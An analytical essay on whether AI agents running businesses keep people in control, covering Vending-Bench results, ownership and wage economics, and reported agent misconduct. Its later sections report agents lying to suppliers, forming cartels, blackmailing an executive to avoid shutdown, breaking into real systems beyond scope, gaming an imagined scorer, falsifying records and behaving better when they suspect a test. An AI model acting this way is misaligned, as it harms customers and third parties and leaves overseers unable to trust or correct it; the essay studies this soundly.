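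Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares newer models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The balances below are from solo runs, while some of the conduct is from the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
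| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, the discounted price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

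The only agent in the table that never lied also earned the most, so an agent doesn't have to cheat to do well. But an agent's balance doesn't show whether it cheated. Running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year costs $810 in fees to its developer, and running GPT-6 Sol costs $104. After subtracting those fees, the two are less than $400 apart, well within the margin of error of about $1,000 that Andon Labs gives for Astra alone. A company that used profit to choose between them would be picking an honest agent or a dishonest one almost by chance.

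Better conduct can also cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), whose title includes the phrase "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier versions and earned less. The improvement didn't carry over to its successor, Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Two versions of one product line can't show that honesty caused the lower earnings, but a developer who looked only at the balance would have counted Opus 4.8 as a step backward.

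Developers may well look mainly at the balance, because most tests of this kind are scored that way. *AutoVend* (2026) lists half a dozen newer simulations of online stores, supermarkets and vending machines, and notes that such tests judge agents mainly by accumulated economic outcome. It adds that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Researchers testing whether agents can run a business are therefore using the same kind of measure that could mislead a business.

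### When the shopkeeper suspects a test

Simulated shops may exaggerate how badly agents would behave in real ones. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the results were closer to a set of observations than a sound basis for ranking models by reliability. A person who lies in a game of poker may be honest at work. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown that current models do.

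Simulations could also make agents look better than they are. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, suspected throughout its year as a shopkeeper that it was being tested. It recalled the published paper, including that every product has a preset price sensitivity. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth.

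peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect of such suspicion on tasks that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. These were a few days' tentative experiments and had nothing to do with shops. But if the result holds up, a clean record in a simulation would say less about how a model will treat real suppliers, and companies would have to watch what it does in ordinary work.

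### Customers, courts and competitors

A defender of the roadmaps can reply that companies run by people already chase crude measures without causing a catastrophe. Between 2002 and 2016, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales goals, gave customers millions of accounts and products without their consent or under false pretences. Customers complained, journalists investigated, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the US government's investigations. A fair comparison would also test human managers in the Arena, with the same instruction that only the final balance counts, and measure how many stayed honest.

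The Arena lacks many of the checks that keep human managers honest. Agents could complain to the organisers, who accepted the complaints but, according to Inc. Russia, never intervened. No court enforced the Sherman Act. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave in a well-policed market, but better evidence of what they will try where policing is absent or slow. Policing was slow at Wells Fargo, where correction took more than a decade even though thousands of employees knew about the misconduct.

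Correction also works only on what people can see. Competitors can punish a high price because customers can compare $2.15 with $2.14, but they are much worse at punishing a false claim about a watch case, and if false claims sell, competition rewards them. Persuasive agents also make customers less able to correct a firm, because a misleading pitch works on the people who would otherwise complain. The 56 percent preference for El and Zou's trained pitches shows that training on simulated customers can make pitches more persuasive to real ones, though the effect is small, comes from a small model, and doesn't show that anyone was fooled. Customers might defend themselves with their own agents, which could check a product description in a second.

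Speed and scale can make a bad practice spread before anyone stops it. Imagine a bank with 100 branches in which someone discovers a misleading but effective pitch. If it spreads by word of mouth to one more branch each week and a regulator stops it after 26 weeks, branches will have used it for a total of

1 + 2 + … + 26 = 351 weeks.

If one AI agent serves every branch and adopts the pitch at once, the total is 100 × 26 = 2,600 weeks, more than seven times as many. Agents can also try far more pitches than people can. In the sales-script example, going from 10 to 1,000 attempts doubled the benefit to customers when a higher score meant better service, and doubled the harm when a higher score meant more pressure on them.

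But software can also be easier to correct than staff. The bank could withdraw the pitch from all 100 branches in an afternoon. Agents also leave records of misconduct that a prosecutor would rarely find in a human sales department. Andon Labs could quote Opus 5.5's calculation of its false prices, and found that Grok 4.7 had written in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. The records help only if somebody keeps them, reads them and can trust them. Fable 5.2 sometimes gave false accounts of its own work, as peralice found when checking its claims against its code.

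A bank could use several measures at once, such as sales, complaints and accounts closed within a year. Neth considers this useful but incomplete, since the measures can still miss whatever nobody can measure. Changing the measures as agents learn to exploit them has the same limit. He finds it more promising to stop pursuing a measure once things start getting worse, even before anyone can say by how much. That requires someone to notice, which is difficult when the damage is delayed, as with a loan that fails years later. It also requires the power to switch the agents off.

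Neth suggests a limit on how much to spend on closer investigation, which is the value people lose when a firm maximizes the measure instead of what they want. In the sales-target example, an adviser who opened 240 unsuitable accounts would leave customers $6,800 a week worse off than one who opened 40 suitable ones. By that standard, interviewing customers a year later would be worth almost any realistic cost. But the bank would pay for the interviews and probably sell fewer accounts, while customers would receive most of the benefit.

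## Whether ownership keeps people in control

An owner doesn't have to understand her firm's decisions to benefit from them. Most shareholders of large companies have never met the managers, but they receive dividends, vote for directors and can sell their shares. Company roadmaps assume this arrangement would still work if AI agents ran the business. If so, people could lose their jobs and much of their ability to check what agents do, but still decide as owners what the output is for.

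### Why an aligned firm would stop serving its owners

Christiano questioned Critch about this in the comments on the production web story, in which automated companies trade among themselves until people die out. He accepted that a firm whose AI systems served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that competition only forces a firm to produce and reinvest, and doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. He couldn't see why a firm trying to benefit its shareholders would stop paying them. He pointed out that people already trade under competitive pressure, and that most of what they make ends up as things people want.

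Christiano found the later parts of the story more puzzling. The machines can still build and power factories, so if they were aligned, they would presumably put the same effort into keeping their owners alive when food and oxygen were running out. He concluded that the systems in the story could serve the people they act for much better, know this and don't care. On his reading, the danger comes from a failure of intent alignment, and the story gives little reason to fear firms whose agents are aligned.

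Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as yes-or-no, when it comes in degrees and a shortfall too small to notice in one decision can matter over many. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times, for example, gives practically zero. In his example of the board that drops its check-ins, the automated chief executive still satisfies the board with each decision, but alignment slips because firms find it easier to reach agreements about simple aims, such as production, than about complicated ones, such as protecting human life.

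The multiplication makes this sound more inevitable than it is, because it assumes that errors build up uncorrected. The comparison fits a firm whose owner has stopped checking on it. But if an ordering agent's small mistakes are unrelated, many will cancel out, and an owner who looks at the firm once a year can correct a steady drift.

Christiano considers Critch's chief executive more than slightly misaligned. To him, a system that pleases its principals from day to day while moving further from what they want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't return them unless you check on him every day.

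They disagreed partly about a word, but also about what new researchers should work on. Critch wanted them to study how AI-run companies and countries could reach agreements, because he expected companies to try hard to align their own systems anyway. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, and that many customers would be reasonably happy with systems that please the board and pass every audit people can understand, so commercial incentives might not make those systems safe. This concession is important because his defence of ownership depends on aligned firms, and he doubts that the market will reliably produce them.

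Critch conceded that the firms in his story are imperfectly aligned and that better alignment would help, while Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. So both accept that a single firm's owners are safer the better its agents are aligned. They disagree about whether competition would gradually weaken that alignment.

### What it costs to look after people

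Critch mainly worries that firms with no plan except to acquire more resources will beat firms that spend some of their resources on people. Christiano thinks this advantage is tiny. His example is an investor who saves 95 percent of her income in a world where the average is 99 percent. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, her share falls by about 31 percent.

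Much depends on whether looking after people costs a fixed amount or a fixed share of income. Imagine two groups of firms, each with capital of 100 that earns 10 percent a year. One group reinvests everything. The other pays its human owners 5 a year and reinvests the rest. After t years, their capital is

100 × 1.1ᵗ for the group that pays nothing, and
50 + 50 × 1.1ᵗ for the group that pays its owners.

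The paying group falls toward half the size of its rival but no further, because 5 a year soon becomes a trivial expense. If it paid out half its income instead, it would grow at only 5 percent, and after a century it would have less than 1 percent of its rival's capital. Christiano is therefore right that providing everyone with a secure living needn't be ruinous in a growing economy, though giving them a constant share of the wealth could be.

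With the same figures, Critch's worry would be serious only if the owners' needs were high at the start. If they needed 9 a year then, their group would end up with a tenth of its rival's capital. If they needed more than 10, it would go bankrupt. Critch concedes that supporting people costs little in the long run, and his argument is about the early years.

Critch imagines two rival countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, a business culture focused only on power makes firms slightly more productive, in steps too small to alarm the country's leaders. By the time the other country feels threatened, the first country's leaders can no longer suppress the culture, and the other country copies it. Christiano asked what gives this culture its advantage. Critch suggested that the productive parts of each country would cooperate well because they share the same simple goal. But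 these firms compete, and Christiano pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose to one that sold them. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Ordinary profit-seeking firms would do that too, so the example doesn't explain why firms that ignore people would win.

Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought governments would step in, because the United States, its allies and China have regulated companies and even invaded countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them, only a handful of governments would need to agree to act, and their leaders' own lives would be at stake. Shulman acknowledged that this might fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch was less confident. He estimated at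 least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, compared with at most around 3 percent for a takeover by a single system.

### What company law secures

Owners can rely on the law as well as their agents' good intentions. In Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, the law puts a board in charge of the business and requires every director to be human. British law lets one company serve as a director of another, but every company needs at least one human director. Directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). Shareholders can vote directors out or sue.

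These rules make someone answerable but require little understanding from that person. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and from experts chosen with reasonable care. It also lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness. Courts expect boards to make an honest effort to monitor serious risks, but shareholders rarely win cases claiming that a board failed to do so. At an automated wholesaler, a director who listened to an officer's summary of the agents' report, asked a few questions and approved it would probably not be held liable. It is less clear whether she could rely on the agents directly, because the statute refers to people.

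Some legal scholars have looked for ways to run a company without human directors or members. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might do this with a limited liability company, which needs no board. The founder would write an operating agreement that gives every decision to software, then resign, leaving the company with no human members. But many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and the lawyer Matthew Scherer has disputed Bayern's reading of the law. Lynn LoPucki was more worried in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), because states and countries compete for company registrations and one permissive place could host such companies for everyone else. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson have proposed, for other reasons, that service firms should be able to fill board seats, and such a firm could leave the judgment to AI.

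The risk scenarios don't depend on any of these devices. In Critch's scenario, companies keep their boards, but the boards stop understanding what the companies do. Appointing a human director with nominal oversight satisfies the law and is much easier than setting up a company without members. Owners who notice a problem still have the legal right to replace the directors and change course, but this helps only if the company's systems carry out the order.

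Even perfect enforcement would mainly protect people as shareholders. One reader of the exchange between Christiano and Critch pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, which leaves her worse off overall despite the gain on her shares. A similar problem arises when every firm replaces its workers, because most shareholders are also workers, customers and citizens.

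### From one firm to every firm

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how AI might replace the staff of a large office-based company from the bottom up. They imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that works 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than any junior employee, for $10,000 a year per job, a saving of at least 80 percent. She doesn't fire anyone at first, but she hires fewer graduates. Later systems work better when junior staff don't interrupt them, and the next recession gives her an excuse for layoffs. Middle managers go next, and then senior ones. In the last of six stages, the boards of a few firms decide that the executives are also less capable than the AI, and those firms are left with no employees.

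Drago and Laine admit that their account of the last stage is the most speculative. Regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical investors could slow the process, and people may keep an advantage in long-term planning and taste. But each step makes money for the owners, so someone who owned one such firm and had no other stake in the economy would have little reason to object.

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when most firms hand work to AI. They compare it to the "resource curse" of some oil-rich states, whose governments neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil rather than from taxing people's work. If AI supplied most of the income, governments and companies would have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them.

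Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states. They think that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Workers also have leverage over firms because they can strike or refuse to work in an industry they consider harmful. If only the wholesaler automates, its former clerks can take their skills to a competitor, but they lose their leverage if every wholesaler automates, because none of them would need the clerks' work.

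The serious problem with the loss of wages is that people without capital would have less say in what firms produce. Total demand could stay high, because the money firms save on wages goes to their owners, to AI companies or to the state, and somebody spends or invests it. But that demand could shift, for example from family homes to datacentres.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models how automation affects wages. The two economists treat work as tasks that differ in complexity, and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation advances faster than the supply of machines grows. In another scenario, which Drago and Laine mention,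 automation advances quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply before recovering.

A simpler example shows the mechanism. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each product requires ten tasks, and a worker or a machine can do one task a day. Because firms compete, owners can charge almost nothing for their machines when there are more than anyone needs.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Products per day | Daily pay per worker, in products |
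|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 10 | 150 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 9 of 10 | 450 | 55 | 0.1 |
| All 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.1 |

With nine tasks automated and plenty of machines, all 100 workers do the one remaining task. Nobody can make anything without them, so they earn ten times as much as they did at the start. If there are only 450 machines, some workers have to do machine work, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine would earn. Pay also falls to that level once machines can do the tenth task, a drop of nine-tenths, even though output rises by a tenth.

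In this example, pay only falls back to its original level. Drago and Laine cite two reasons from the writer Matthew Barnett why it could fall further. Owners of things in fixed supply, such as land, might take a growing share of output, and people can't work for less than it costs to feed them, whereas machines can.

The most optimistic reply is that a tenth task will always remain. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson points to farming, where machines replaced most of the workers and people found other valuable things to do. But those workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't yet do. Work that customers want from a person, such as nursing or live music, is more likely to remain as the tenth task. But customers can buy less of it if it becomes expensive, whereas every product in the table needs all ten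 tasks. Such work might keep many people employed without giving them much of a growing economy's income.

### Living on capital

If wages fall, people could live on what they own. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They explain that in the past, when there weren't enough hands to use a growing stock of hammers, each hammer became less valuable and the hands became more valuable. This limited the inequality that capital alone could produce, but the limit disappears if machines can work without people.

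Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, here σ. In a standard model, when capital per worker doubles, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

2^((σ − 1) ÷ σ).

In an economy where capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, doubling the capital lowers capital's share to 25 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, and raises it to about 49 percent if σ is 2. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, notes that most estimates put σ well below 1, too low for Piketty's spiral. But the reply finds it plausible that robots will make substitution easier once they can do enough of what workers do. Past estimates are based on machines that needed operators, so they can't rule this out.

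Differences in saving and returns would then matter far more than they do now. If one family earns 8 percent on its capital and saves four-fifths of the return, while a family with a tenth as much capital earns 5 percent and saves two-fifths, the richer family goes from having 10 times as much to about 83 times as much after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to lead to ever-increasing inequality, and Patel says they see no obvious solution.

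According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households already hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own. In the earlier example, an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. If the richest tenth own nine-tenths of all capital in that economy and, for simplicity, all wages go to the other households, those other households receive 64 units, 60 from wages and 4 from capital. If AI then triples output and cuts wages to 10 percent of it, they receive 30 from wages and 27 from capital. Their total falls to 57, so they are slightly poorer in an economy three times as large.

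If redistributed, a tax of about 3 percent on the richest tenth's capital income would bring everyone else back to 64. Tripling everyone else's income along with the economy would take a tax of about 56 percent, which would still leave the richest tenth with nearly three times what they had before. In a passage quoted in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become unusually generous. A single country would have more trouble taxing capital, because owners could move it elsewhere.

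Whether such a tax would last is a political question. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution makes the state responsible for keeping the economy aligned with people. A government depends on its citizens when it taxes their work, but that dependence reverses when they live on its payments. Norway is an encouraging exception to the resource curse, having stayed democratic and saved much of its oil revenue in a public fund. But it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Its example is a reason to set up public ownership of AI capital early, while citizens still have that leverage.

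Property also depends on someone to enforce it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume a world that continues to support humanity. According to Slashdot, Thompson sees a contradiction in assuming that AI dominates everything while property law stays stable. AI dominance and stable property law can coexist if the AI systems that run courts and police apply the law faithfully, as Christiano's aligned firms would. If they don't, shareholders have only the rights those systems choose to honour. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, in which case part of the capital income would go to no human.

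### What the labour market shows so far

The best-known evidence that AI is displacing workers comes from a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. In August 2026, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In the first version of the study, a year earlier, they used records from the payroll company ADP and found a relative decline of 13 percent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This looks like Drago and Laine's first stage, in which firms hire fewer beginners but dismiss hardly anyone.

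Other causes may have contributed. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and firms that cut back often start with new recruits. The 2025 version still found a gap among workers at the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the whole gap. But the title of the 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and a gap between groups of young workers doesn't show how many jobs the economy has lost, since some of those who didn't become programmers may have found other work.

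Humlum and Vestergaard found even less in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their data end in 2024, when most of these workers were using chatbots, so the study covers stage 1 and provides little evidence about agents.

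More recent work suggests why large gains on one task may not remove many jobs. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. This fits Narayanan's point that people still do the work between the tasks AI takes over. Adoption is also limited. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, report that the share of American firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

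No company in these data has reached stage 4, so neither the losses among young workers nor the healthy totals are much evidence about it. In the third row of the table, workers earn the most just before machines learn the last task, so good wages alone are not reassuring. But wages would also be high if machines never learned that task. A fall over several years in labour's share of national income would be stronger evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument than fewer vacancies for young programmers.

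They also propose measuring control directly, by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures could reveal a change in control while wages and dividends were still rising. Companies would have to collect and disclose them, and few have published anything similar, though Anthropic has published an index of who leads its research.

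## Whether the AI systems act on aims of their own

An owner's legal rights give her little control if the AI agents that carry out her orders are working against her. Most takeover scenarios require such agents. The companies assume in their roadmaps that agents will not work against their owners, but people could gradually lose influence even if that is true. Agents have broken rules in many tests, and in 2026 some broke into real companies. How far this supports the takeover scenarios depends on why they did it.

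### One purchase, four explanations

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $10,000 without approval, and the finance director discovers that it has spent $30,000 on valves. The agent may have made an error, such as applying the wrong limit. It may have knowingly exceeded its authority because a customer was waiting and no smaller order would do. It may have been gaming a measure, since an agent scored on how rarely stock runs out can get a perfect score by buying three years' supply. Or it may have been seeking influence, perhaps by favouring a supplier whose ordering system only the agent can operate, which would make the agent harder to replace.

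The invoice looks the same under each explanation, so to tell them apart the director has to read the agent's records and see what it does when she changes its situation.

| Explanation | What the records would show | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent gets the limit wrong | Correct information |
| Exceeding scope | The agent knows the limit and looks for a way around it | Permission to report that the task can't be done within the rules |
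| Gaming a measure | The agent plans around its score, not the firm's needs | A better measure |
| Seeking influence | The agent gives up profit or score to keep its access, or hides from people who could remove it | None of these changes |

A patient influence-seeker could pretend that one of these changes had cured it. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the director thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent seeks influence. She corrects the limit, and the agent behaves well for a month, as an agent without such aims would 95 percent of the time. If an influence-seeker knew about the trial and would behave well 90 percent of the time, the chance that she has one is now

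(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5%.

She has learned almost nothing. If the influence-seeker didn't know about the trial and would behave well only 20 percent of the time, the same month of good behavior would lower the chance to 2.3 percent.

Researchers often describe agents as wanting or believing things. These words are shorthand for patterns in what agents do and in the reasoning they write out as they work, though this written reasoning may be incomplete.

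### Blackmail in a staged office

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tried to provoke AI models into acting against their employers. It put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies where they could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model has instructions to promote American competitiveness. It then reads emails showing that the company is changing direction, that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

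None of the models used blackmail when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, so the behaviour wasn't random. Some models did use blackmail when the researchers told them that their replacement would share their goal, which looks more like protecting a position than pursuing the assigned goal. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic attributing the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use.

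The obvious criticism is that Anthropic staged the choice. The models had few ways to save their goal except blackmail, and the affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a handful of emails. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might treat such a detail as something it was meant to use, like a gun on the wall in a play. A real inbox holds thousands of dull messages, and a real employee could complain to someone else. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) makes a broader complaint, comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the apes' behavior.

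Anthropic's control runs partly address this complaint by showing that the blackmail depended on the pressure, but they don't measure how often ordinary office work would create that much pressure.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test. This is evidence against the model only playing along with an obvious test, though it may have said the situation was real as part of playing along. Anthropic reported later in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved in these tests, but this is weaker evidence of good behaviour because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

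### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR then asked AI companies to find out what "motives" led to such incidents and how training had produced those motives, ideally with the help of independent researchers.

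OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate its agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program in one prescribed way, but this was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

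The agents had found a way to produce the correct answers within hours. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave this as a reason and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

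Three of the explanations for the valve order clearly apply here. The agents were wrong about the scorer, they were trying to game it, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent reasoned that the target was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too.

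Influence-seeking is harder to judge. The agents gathered passwords and access well beyond what any one of them needed, and a single agent coordinated the work of hundreds of others. In a firm, this would look like an attempt to take over, but the agents seem to have sought the access mostly to pass the test. Some also gave up their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help the rest, and one that still had a large budget called its sacrifice "rational". This is the opposite of the self-protection in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because a group of copies with a shared aim could lose some members and still pursue it. OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which may explain why they helped one another, but the investigation didn't cover training.

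Ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents. One agent refused to take part, and another kept using stolen credentials but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and gave up the idea when another agent objected. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent actually alerted one. Some agents thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it.

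The agents did try to deceive, but mostly to get past the scorer they imagined and automated security checks, and rarely to evade people. An agent falsified actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were all small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. This matters for any company that expects an agent's records to reveal its motives.

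Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attacking agents. It often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Companies whose agents check other agents have the same problem. The investigators also didn't have time to check the counts of motives carefully. They had no access to the unreleased model behind the other 95 percent, and their remit didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

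### Three break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations in six of them. In each of the six, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a piece of hidden information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

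| Model | What happened | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data, over four runs | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems and gave it access to a security company | Talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation |
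| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models pursued a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems right for most of what happened, because the models' task was to attack and someone had given them false information about where they were.

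This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says that in the runs where the model continued, it did so because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's detailed account mentions this reasoning in only two of the four runs and gives no reason for the others. Mythos 5 raises a different problem. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the setting was fake. An agent that is good at finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply could do a lot of damage even if its only aim is to finish its task. Mythos 5 also tried to obtain money, but only to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account.

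Agents have also exceeded their scope in more routine settings. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* says that, in rare cases, Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails to complete its tasks, and that it aggressively collected login credentials during internal pilot use. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved in September 2026, also exceeded its scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Its lapses are a good reason to delay a product, but they don't show what the model was aiming at.

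Instructions and competition seem to strongly affect how AI systems behave. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when instructed to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective. In another experiment, where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, according to @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). This could be an early form of influence-seeking or just an effective way to win. Researchers could test which by rerunning the experiment with nothing to compete for. If the agent still shut down other agents, competition would not explain it.

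### What a "low" rating covers

Anthropic regularly estimates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In another assessment, Anthropic kept the "very low" rating but judged the risk higher than before, after seeing "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks".

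The rating rose to "low" after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the disclosures had made the company less certain. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later. So Anthropic treated the incidents as evidence about alignment, although it had described its own as mainly operational.

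The argument for the rating relies more on the models' motives than on the company's controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe misalignment across all settings is "very unlikely". If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company also warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

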